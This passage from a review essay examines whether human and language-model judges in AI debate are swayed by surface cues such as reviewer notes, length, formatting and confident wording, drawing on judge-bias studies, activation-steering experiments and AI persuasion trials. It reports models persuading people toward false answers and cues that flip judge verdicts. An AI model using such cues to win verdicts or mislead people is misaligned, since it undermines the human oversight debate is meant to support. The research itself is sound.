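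Higher stakes may not stop people from relying on surface features when the evidence is unclear. In *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) gave participants a description of a telephone answering machine, attributed to either Consumer Reports, a respected testing magazine, or the discount store Kmart. When the description was clearly good or bad, participants who thought their opinion was important judged the machine on its features. When it was ambiguous, such participants thought just as carefully, but the source influenced their judgment. Debate is meant for questions that judges can't check unaided, so paying judges more or telling them to concentrate may help less than giving them something to check.

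These theories do not cover the role of an opponent in debate. In the 1981 experiment, nobody told the students that the high school class had good data or that the commission's report was thin. An opponent can point out such things, which can increase w for a judge who would not have found the weakness alone. But the judge still has to decide whether to believe the opponent, and an unclear exchange might leave both sides relying on the same cues.

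### Do the theories apply to language models?

Motivation has no clear equivalent in language models, which have no personal stake in a verdict and do not get bored. Ability does have an equivalent, because a model may lack the knowledge to check a claim or may have to answer without reasoning first. If the theories apply to models, surface cues should affect weaker models more, have less effect when a model reasons before its verdict, and matter most on close questions.

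The study by Xu and colleagues bears on the first two predictions. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects from school mathematics to medicine, and collected one answer to each question from a pool of six models. They then made a favorable and an unfavorable version of every answer for each of seven cues. Seven language models from 2024 and 2025 scored all the versions from 1 to 10. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model they studied most closely, gave the original answers an average score of 5.84.

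| Cue | Favorable version | Change in score | Unfavorable version | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinion | Most reviewers liked it | −0.46 | Most disliked it | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | From a positively viewed group | −0.19 | From a negatively viewed group | −0.94 |
| Citations | Plausible reference added | +0.02 | Marked "citation needed" | −0.79 |
| Length | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Slightly shorter | −0.60 |
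| Editing | "Carefully revised" | +0.77 | "Raw AI output" | −0.57 |
| Source model | GPT-4 | +0.01 | GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Tone | Scholarly words | +0.17 | Emotional words | −0.07 |

All seven judges penalized unfavorable cues much more than they rewarded favorable ones. Averaged over the seven cues, the unfavorable versions lost 0.94 points with Qwen3-14B, 0.85 with Llama-3.1-8B, 0.61 with the larger Llama-3.3-70B and 0.36 with GPT-4.1. The stronger judges were less affected, as the theories predict, though the smallest model was not the most affected.

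Reasoning before the verdict did not protect GPT-4.1 from unfavorable cues. When Xu and colleagues asked it to be a fair judge, the cues lowered its scores by 0.75 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 0.86 with it. When they asked it to be strict, the drops were 0.36 and 0.35. People who take more time to think should rely less on cues, so this is evidence against a close parallel between people and models. But a model can also reason about the cue, for example by explaining that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful, and the theories also allow a cue to affect how a person reads the arguments.

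The judges may also have had little besides surface features to judge by. Xu and colleagues describe a prompt that contains both the question and the answer, but the templates they print have a place only for the answer. If the judges never saw the question, they were like people who can't check the evidence, and the large effects of notes and labels would be less surprising.

Most of the cues in the table also carry some information, since an answer that most reviewers disliked may well be worse. Xu and colleagues therefore asked graduate students to compare answers with and without the notes about reviewers, identity, citations and editing. The students rated the two versions as almost equally good, and the researchers concluded that the models were overreacting. However, the students saw both versions side by side and could tell that the answer was the same, whereas the models scored each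 version separately. The comparison shows that the text was no worse, but not that people would have ignored a bad review if they had seen only one version.

### Inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also examined three open models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They recorded these for every answer at the last word before the score. The activations for unaltered answers formed a compact cluster, and those for most answers with a cue lay some distance away. They estimated the direction of this shift from cases where a cue had changed the score by at least two points. For three unfavorable cues, moving the activations back along this direction removed 52% to 62% of the difference in scores.

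One of their controls bears on whether models have anything like a general peripheral route. The researchers replaced the direction for one cue with the direction for another, keeping the size of the push the same. When the cue was a bad review, the correct direction moved scores by 3.43 points, the directions for other cues by 1.38 on average, and random directions by 0.31. The pattern was similar for the other three cues they tested. Because other cues' directions had more effect than random ones, the seven cues seem to share something. But the correct direction had the largest effect, so each cue also seems to act partly through something specific to it, rather than only through one general tendency to judge by appearances.

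A simple detector using the judge's activations could tell altered answers from unaltered ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.97 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), even when the score had not changed. Predicting whether the score would fall by at least a point was harder. A detector that used only the activations along the bias directions reached 0.82 on three benchmarks not used in its training, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. The judge's activations therefore almost always contain a trace of the cue, but its score changes only some of the time. Similarly, people on the central route can notice a speaker's credentials and set them aside.

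This similarity has limits. Xu and colleagues did not test the theories' prediction that a cue lowers the score mainly when the answer is hard to evaluate. They estimated the direction only from cases where the cue had worked, so it describes successful biases better than failed ones. Their experiments show that steering along the direction is enough to change a score, but they note that the model may normally arrive at a biased score in some other way. The three models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and they scored single answers, whereas a debate judge chooses between two.

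### Close calls

The third prediction, that cues matter most on close questions, fits the finding of Lukassen and colleagues that typed models reversed 30% of their least certain verdicts and 3% of their most certain ones. Each additional 0.1 of probability roughly halved the odds of a reversal (odds ratio 0.47, confidence interval 0.45 to 0.48), and this effect was about as strong in each of the eight models. Lukassen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues that found a similar pattern when the two answers swapped places. In that experiment, the typed model Jev reversed 46% of its least certain verdicts, but only 3 of 1,293 verdicts with a probability of at least 0.9.

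This result supports the theories less than it appears to, because close verdicts would flip more often even if a cue pushed every verdict equally hard. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a probability of 0.6 is 0.41 and a probability of 0.9 is 2.20. A cue that subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds lowers the first probability to 0.48, which reverses the verdict, and the second to 0.85, which does not. A small e in the earlier formula can explain these flips alone, with no change in how the judge reads. The theories also predict that a judge reads differently when a question is hard. To test this, researchers would have to check whether the push itself is larger for uncertain verdicts.

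An equal push cannot explain the two exceptions, emotional tone and fake citations on the better answer. To reverse a verdict held with probability 0.95, a cue has to change the log-odds by more than 2.9, about six times the push in the example. A surface feature may be that powerful. But if the judges were reacting to lost clarity or an implausible source, the elaboration likelihood model would class the cue as an argument.

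Lukassen and colleagues suggest treating a judge's uncertainty as a warning and passing close calls to a second judge, but two of their other findings limit this approach. First, the probabilities are not always reliable. Solar Decide, one of the typed models, was 90% sure on average on the alignment set but right only 67% of the time. Second, judges tend to be swayed on the same prompts. When a cue reversed one typed model's verdict, it reversed a 2026 language model's verdict on the same prompt 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the typed model's verdict had not changed. A person may be a better second judge if people make mistakes on different questions than models do. The human judges of Michael and colleagues also gave probabilities, so experimenters could use the same analysis to test whether cues also reverse people's close calls.

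## Do longer and better-formatted arguments win?

A debater can lengthen a speech by repeating points or adding new ones, and can make it easier to scan with headings and bullet points. A judge can notice length and formatting without following the argument, so judges may plausibly use them as the shortcuts that persuasion theories describe.

### The number of reasons

Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, gave students a message with three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak. Students who would not be affected by the issue agreed more after nine arguments than after three, whatever their quality. Students who would be affected agreed more after nine strong arguments than after three, but less after nine weak ones. The affected students weighed the arguments themselves, while the others relied on how many there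 were.

These results seem to conflict with Chaiken's, whose uninvolved participants responded to the communicator's likability but not to the number of arguments. One possible explanation is that people who are not thinking hard use whichever cue is easiest to notice, and likability may be easier to notice than the number of arguments. Neither experiment shows that extra words alone persuade anyone, since nine arguments contain more reasons than three.

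### How language models came to favor length

People also tend to prefer longer answers when they compare chatbots. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. In 2024 its operators added a ranking that adjusts for style, because answers that were longer or had more headings, lists and bold type won more votes. Length had the strongest association with winning. But we can't tell from the votes whether visitors liked the length itself or the extra content that came with it.

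Reward models, which learn from human preferences, also learned to favor longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of that improvement.

Language-model judges had this bias too. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Saito and colleagues in which model judges favored longer answers more than people did. The bias affected AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language-model judge compares a system's answers with those of a reference model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) corrected for it by estimating how often a system would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. For example, if the log-odds that a system wins are 0.2 + 0.5d, where d is how much longer its answer is in standard units, a system whose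 answers are one unit longer wins 67% of comparisons. Setting d to zero gives a corrected rate of 55%. The correction also removes any advantage earned by including more useful content, because that content makes the answer longer too.

### Padding and newer judges

Language-model judges no longer all respond to length in the same way. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges between April and June 2025 on 50 questions about mathematics, coding, facts, writing and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer to each question, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version averaging 178. Soumik intended the expansion to elaborate without adding facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

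| Judge | Minimal prompt | Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | Reasoning plus scoring criteria, in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred longer answers, but the evidence that Claude preferred shorter ones is weak. Claude's score of −0.12 comes from a net difference of six pairs out of 50. A judge that chose at random and never called a tie would score zero on average, with a standard error of 0.14, so chance could easily produce this difference. Claude's preference also reversed under both of the other prompts.

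In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion came out shorter than the base answer. Soumik checked which answer was actually longer, so the score does measure a preference for length, but in those 16 pairs the longer answer was the one without the filler.

When judges were asked to reason before giving a verdict, their preference for longer answers stayed the same or increased in all five models, and GPT-4o went from neutral to a score of +0.26. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning reduces bias in general, but their own length test gives little support for this. Making the worse answer longer reversed 31% of correct verdicts by o4-mini and 23% by DeepSeek-R1, both of which reason at length before answering, compared with 13% by Kimi K2, which does not, and 11% by Claude 3.7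 Sonnet.

Models trained specifically to judge did worse in this test. The same change reversed 24% of Selene's correct verdicts, 51% of Prometheus's, 59% of JudgeLM's and 74% of Auto-J's. Some of these reversals may have been justified, because Zhou and colleagues also had the rewriter weaken the length cue in the better answer. That presumably means shortening it, which may have removed useful detail.

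Soumik used a second set of 25 pairs to test whether judges can recognize a more complete answer. Each pair contained a full answer, averaging 485 words, and a version cut at a sentence boundary after about 40% of the text. All five judges chose the full answer in 88% to 100% of cases. A preference for length would explain this for Llama and Gemini. Claude and GPT-4o had shown no such preference under the same prompt, so they probably noticed that something was missing. This may have been easy, since an answer cut off partway through often looks unfinished.

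Lukassen and colleagues, by contrast, padded answers of unequal quality. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer.

| Judge | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
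| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding in both better and worse answers. The five models from 2026 penalized it, and their accuracy fell by 10 to 19 percentage points when the better answer was padded. Clef Flash, a recent typed decision model, still rewarded padding, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 86% when the worse answer was padded.

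Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred longer answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash penalized padding, but these results don't establish that developers overcorrected between 2025 and 2026, because the two experiments used different prompts and lengthened answers differently. Soumik used a minimal prompt, while Lukassen and colleagues used a much longer one that warned judges about length. Soumik's expansions also added elaboration instead of pure repetition. GPT-4o was close to neutral in both experiments, which gives some reason to think that the models differ as well as the tests. To settle the question, researchers would have to run old and new versions of the same model on the same pairs with the same prompt.

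### When disliking padding is a mistake

Soumik describes Claude's slight preference for shorter answers as sensitivity to quality, whereas Lukassen and colleagues count a penalty for padding as a bias. Both descriptions can be right. If two answers have the same content, it is reasonable to choose the one without filler because it is quicker to read. But rejecting an otherwise better answer for its padding gives too much weight to a minor fault.

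In the mathematics pairs of Lukassen and colleagues, the worse answer is slangy or confusing. When the better answer was padded with redundant sentences, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the worse one in a quarter of cases, even though it was still slangy or confusing. The model's accuracy without padding was 94%. It would be about 86% if padding were equally likely on either answer, and about 82% if the padding were on the better answer in seven cases out of ten.

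Like emotional rewrites, padding may make an answer less clear, so judges can legitimately mark it down in these pairs. This reason is much weaker in a debate, because repeating a true claim does not make it false. If a judge penalizes padding, a debater with the wrong answer can win by being brief. Many debate experiments limit speech length, which reduces differences in length but doesn't stop debaters from filling the space with repetition.

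### Headings, lists and bold type

Layout should be easier to isolate than length, since a writer can add bullet points without adding information. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each of the 50 questions with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold type with symbols such as asterisks. Judges saw each pair in both orders, so any preference for the first answer would cancel out. The first three columns below give the score for formatted answers, calculated like the score for length. The last gives the share of 30 pairs on which each judge chose the formatted answer, compared with two people who read the same pairs.

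| Judge | All topics | Mathematics and reasoning | Creative writing | Formatted answer chosen, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |
| Two people | | | | 57% |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred formatting, and for all of them except Llama this preference exceeded the preference for length by at least 0.36. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 always chose the formatted answer on mathematics, while on creative writing Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred plain prose. This suggests that part of the effect may be reasonable, since a numbered list makes the steps of a calculation easier to follow but does little for a story.

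Soumik argues that the models' preference for formatting is a bias, because people did not share it, but the human comparison is small. One of the two annotators was Soumik, who knew the purpose of the experiment, and the two agreed on only 53% of pairs. Their combined preference for formatting was 57%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 points either way, so they may have had no preference. The interval still excludes the Gemini models' 90% and 97%, so those models probably do overvalue formatting on these pairs. The result for Llama is less certain.

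Lukassen and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which rich formatting influenced both human and language-model judges. People and models may respond differently to formatting because people see the finished headings and bold type, while a language model receives the symbols that produce them as part of the text.

To illustrate their formatting test, Zhou and colleagues add a bold heading, "Analysis Summary", and the phrase "After careful calculation" to the false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. The phrase also makes the claim sound more confident, so a judge that changes its verdict may be responding to more than the layout. The test's rewrites reversed 12% of Kimi K2's correct verdicts, 14% of o4-mini's, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 41% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

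Formatting swayed reward models more than it swayed the strongest general-purpose judges. Across the seven reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested, formatting reversed 20% to 50% of correct verdicts, and it had more effect than length in six. Developers use reward models to train other systems, which could therefore learn to add headings and bold type whether or not they help the reader.

The wording may have changed in both studies. Soumik's pairs have the same content but may differ in wording, because a language model wrote both versions. Deleting the Markdown symbols with a script would keep every word, but a list often reads badly without its bullets and line breaks, so even this would change more than the layout. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for formatting, from +0.68 to +0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from +0.76 to +0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not the preference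 for length. This suggests that the two biases are at least partly separate, and that a remedy for one may leave the other in place or make it worse.

### Length or information?

When people favor longer arguments, the facts those arguments appear to contain may matter more than the length itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom. Each person rated a political statement, talked to one of 19 language models that tried to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

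They randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. The researchers used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in the conversations. Strategies that led to more claims were more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38).

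The number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. The researchers also made two open models, Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.1-405B, more persuasive by generating at least 12 replies at each turn and sending the one that a reward model predicted would change the listener's mind most. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims account for about 0.35 points of the gain. The rest must have had other causes, such as better choice of claims or better wording.

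Hackenburg and colleagues found that the prompts and training methods that increased persuasion also systematically reduced the factual accuracy of what the models said. Claims did not have to be true to help persuade people. Some participants may have treated the number of claims as a cue, as Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved students did. Others may have weighed each claim carefully and believed it because they had no way to check it.

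An experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly limited the length of the AI's messages. The paper compared AI systems with 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost immediately. The AI was 4.6 points more persuasive.

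The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their past conversations. Their messages became 19% longer and contained 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI still led them by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 51 words, sent at a human pace, its lead disappeared.

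This is good evidence that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could say and how quickly, but it doesn't show which mattered. The researchers limited length and speed together, and shorter messages also leave less room for checkable claims. The coaching results don't settle whether the number of claims matters. The debaters' 54% increase in claims was only 1.6 per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would add about half a point, too little for this experiment to detect. To separate length from information, an experiment would have to vary them independently, for example by comparing a 300-word message with three claims to one with twelve.

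These experiments measured changes in political opinion, not whether people found the right answer, and nobody argued the other side. In a debate, an opponent could point out false claims. But refuting a claim often takes more words than making it, so under an equal word limit the opponent may have room to answer only a few of twelve claims. Irving and colleagues proposed that exposing one misleading point should be enough to win, which would solve this problem if judges followed the rule. A judge who instead counts unanswered points would reward the debater who made the most claims.

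## Do confident and fluent arguments win?

A debater can state every claim as certain, and a judge who can't check the claims may take that certainty as a sign of knowledge. This is often reasonable with human speakers, because people tend to sound surer of what they know. Clear prose can similarly win a judge over. Neither confidence nor clarity makes a claim true, but confidence, unlike padding or bold type, can be evidence of whether it is.

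### The confidence heuristic

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that stocks he gave a 70% chance rose about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. His confidence made him seem more knowledgeable in the second and third experiments, and made him seem to have been right more often in the third. Price and Stone concluded that people use a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and makes more correct predictions.

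Sounding sure does not change how often an adviser is right. If one adviser gives a stock a 70% chance of rising and another gives it 95%, both predict a rise, so they are right or wrong together. But if such stocks rise 70% of the time, the 95% forecast is worse. Its average squared error is 0.27, compared with 0.21 for the 70% forecast. Even answering 50% every time would give an error of 0.25, still better than the 95% forecast.

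The third experiment suggested that students with a high need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly, although the persuasion theories suggest that such people should rely less on this shortcut. Their preference may have come from reasoning that a forecaster who commits himself must have grounds for it, rather than from inattention.

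### When a confident adviser is wrong

Confidence can also count against a speaker. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that an error damaged the credibility of confident witnesses more than that of hesitant ones. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants at first found the confident one of two witnesses to a car accident more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

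In a later study by Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), participants chose between two opposing witnesses, a setup closer to a debate. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the choices. Participants trusted witnesses who were sure when they were right and unsure when they were wrong. The researchers think people presume that speakers are calibrated, and so trust confident ones until they see evidence of poor calibration.

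Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how much this correction depends on feedback. Participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, saw an estimate from an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise their own. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% sure, and was either right or wrong about all five people. In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each estimate. On a five-point credibility scale, they rated accurate advisers 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if unsure, and inaccurate advisers 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if unsure.

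In the second study, 377 participants received feedback on the adviser's accuracy for free, could buy it with a lottery ticket, or could not get it. Sah and colleagues measured influence as the share of the distance between the first guess and the advice that participants moved. A participant who guessed 150 pounds, was advised 170 and changed to 165 would score 0.75.

| Feedback on the adviser | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unsure advisers |
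|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When participants got free feedback, the difference in influence between confident and unsure advisers was small enough to be chance. When they got no feedback, confidence raised an adviser's influence by half, and accuracy made no difference because participants had no way to detect it. Confidence also discouraged checking. Among participants who could buy feedback, 53% did so at least once when the adviser sounded unsure, but only 35% did when he sounded sure.

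Debate judges rarely learn the right answer soon after a verdict, so they resemble the participants without free feedback. In the earlier formula, L = we − c, a confident false claim can lower L both by adding to the push c and by reducing w, the share of the evidence the judge takes in. An opponent who exposes the error supplies some of the missing feedback, and the confident debater should then lose more credibility than one who hedged. This works only if the judge accepts that the claim was false.

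Judging speakers by their calibration, or how well their confidence matches their accuracy, may take effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults discredited poorly calibrated speakers but children of five and six did not. Adults were also worse at using calibration when they had to do a second task at the same time. A judge following a long technical debate may have similar difficulty.

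### Hesitant and forceful speech

Sah and colleagues expressed confidence as a percentage, but debaters mostly express it through wording. In *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting*, Erickson, Lind and colleagues (1978) used wording from real trials. They compared a "powerful" style with a "powerless" one, which had many hedges ("I guess"), hesitations ("uh"), intensifiers ("very") and questioning intonation. Participants heard or read the same evidence in one of the two styles. They liked the witness more when the style was powerful, and tended to find the witness more credible.

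The experiment kept the evidence constant but changed several features of speech at once, so it can't show how much the hedges mattered. Intensifiers such as "very" seem to strengthen a claim, yet Erickson and colleagues counted them as marks of weak speech. Adding emphatic words may therefore not have the same effect as removing hedges.

Confidence is least useful as a guide when the speaker means to deceive. In *Using Witness Confidence Can Impair the Ability to Detect Deception*, Tetterton and Warren (2005) had mock jurors assess confident testimony from a witness who was deliberately lying. They concluded that paying attention to confidence could make the lie harder to detect. A debater with the wrong answer is more like that witness than like a witness who is honestly mistaken.

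### Easy reading and judged truth

Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read and understand. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true at about chance level, and the easy ones significantly more often. Reber and Schwarz's explanation is that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth, perhaps because familiar statements are also easy to read and often true.

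The evidence for repetition, another source of fluency, is much stronger. *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis of 51 studies, found that people rated statements they had seen before as truer than new ones, by about half a standard deviation. The evidence on visual clarity is weaker. Experiments by Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) suggest that ease of understanding affects judgments of truth more, while ease of seeing affects judgments of beauty more. In a debate, repeating a false claim may therefore be more persuasive than printing it clearly.

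Wording can also make a claim easier to take in. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)*, gave people unfamiliar sayings that rhymed, such as "woes unite foes", or non-rhyming versions, such as "woes unite enemies". People rated the rhyming sayings as more accurate descriptions of human behavior. The effect shrank when the researchers told them to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. The paired sayings are close to counterfactual rewrites, and the smaller effect suggests that a warning may help human judges discount a cue they can easily see.

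Fluency also affects what readers think of the author. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) ran five experiments, each with fewer than 100 readers. In the first three, readers thought that people who wrote needlessly complex texts were less intelligent. In the fourth, a hard-to-read font had the same effect on an unchanged text. In the fifth, the text was hard to read for an obvious reason, a printer low on toner, and readers overcorrected by judging the author more favorably. These results suggest that unnecessary jargon, which makes text less fluent, could hurt a debater. But small samples tend to exaggerate effects, and the experiments measured opinions of authors, not whether readers believed a false claim.

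### Certainty in AI answers

Language models write fluent, grammatical text whichever answer they defend, and they can sound equally sure of either. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) prompted models to give more or less assertive answers, then compared the factual errors that ordinary annotators reported with those that more careful annotators found. The ordinary annotators tended to miss errors in assertive answers. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive. The models tested are several generations old, but the finding about annotators concerns people, so it is less likely to be out of date.

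People can trust an answer too much even when it contains no words like "certainly". Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely it was that a model's answer was correct. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised people's confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations so that the wording matched the model's own estimate of its accuracy, people's estimates became more accurate. People also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the hedges did more than make them distrust every answer.

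*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedging on 404 people who answered medical questions with help from an AI system. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Hedging helped because people had been relying on the system too much. If the system had been nearly always right, the same hedge could have led them to reject good advice.

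### A quiz against paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested both truthful and deceptive persuasion in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their main study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz on trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two possible answers per question. Some took it alone, and the others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person. On each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned a bonus when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for, and quiz takers earned one for correct answers.

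| Quiz takers' accuracy | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude helped more than a human persuader when it argued for the truth and did more harm when it argued for a falsehood. This setup resembles consultancy. If both cases are equally common, average accuracy is about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human persuader, so on average neither gave people an advantage over working alone.

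Liu, Salvi and colleagues then looked for features of the text that could explain Claude's lead. Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "definitely" that mark the extreme end of a scale. In an analysis with five features, maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point lead (confidence interval 0.7 to 2.7). Claude also hedged less than people did and used fewer boosters (milder intensifiers such as "deeply"), but neither hedging nor boosters predicted whether quiz takers followed the advice.

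Expressed conviction thus explains at most a modest part of the result, and this estimate is correlational. Maximizers were not randomly assigned, so they may stand in for something else about Claude's writing, such as its length. Claude averaged 70 words per chat, while people averaged 14. In the same analysis, word count accounts for 4.8 points, but with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9. The follow-up study with DeepSeek v3 is also evidence against a simple rule that more certainty persuades more. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude, yet quiz takers followed it only slightly more often than they followed people (63% against 59%), a difference that could be due to chance.

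Claude's lead was about 13 points at the first question and shrank by about one point per question. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it. Quiz takers followed Claude 72.6% of the time before such an experience and 60.5% afterwards, compared with 60.0% and 59.1% for human persuaders. This fits the finding that confident speakers lose more when people catch them in an error. Liu, Salvi and colleagues also found more repetitive rhetoric in Claude's messages, so some people may have grown tired of its style, but that would not explain why the decline was concentrated on wrong answers.

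### Assertive wording and model judges

Zhou and colleagues used 351 pairs of answers to test how assertiveness affects language-model judges. In their example, the worse answer includes the claim that 0.11 is "undoubtedly" greater than 0.9.

| Judge | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% |
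| Selene | 43.8% |
| Auto-J | 45.5% |
| Prometheus | 68.4% |
| Seven reward models | 6.3% to 28.1% |

The four strongest general-purpose judges changed few verdicts, and for each of them assertiveness had less effect than length or formatting. Claude changed about 18 of 306 verdicts (5.9%). Some judges change that many when they simply repeat the same test, so chance could account for much of this effect. Prometheus reversed two-thirds of its correct verdicts, too many for chance to explain.

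Because the rewriter also toned down the better answer, as in the other style tests, these figures do not show whether judges reward certainty or punish doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tests the two separately. Its benchmark, EMBER, adds phrases expressing certainty or doubt to a model's answers and checks whether the judge's verdict still follows correctness. All the judges tested, including GPT-4o, tended to mark down answers with either kind of phrase, but they marked down doubt more. So with these judges, removing hedges would help an argument, but adding expressions of certainty would not. This matches Xu and colleagues' finding that unfavorable cues move scores more than favorable ones. EMBER's judges are from 2024, and newer models may treat hedges differently, as they do padding.

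A rough counterpart to fluency for language models is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that models rated low-perplexity texts higher than people did, whether or not the model had written them. The counterpart is imperfect because unsurprising text may also be more correct.

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, compared human and model verdicts on 51 debates, of which 38 were between a person and a language model. The second speaker was always a language model. Human annotators named the two sides as winners about equally often, 39% for the first speaker and 37% for the second, and called the rest draws. Model judges picked the second speaker 62% of the time on average. They may have preferred its more polished prose, but a preference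 for the last speaker or for text written by a model would look the same.

### When confidence is evidence

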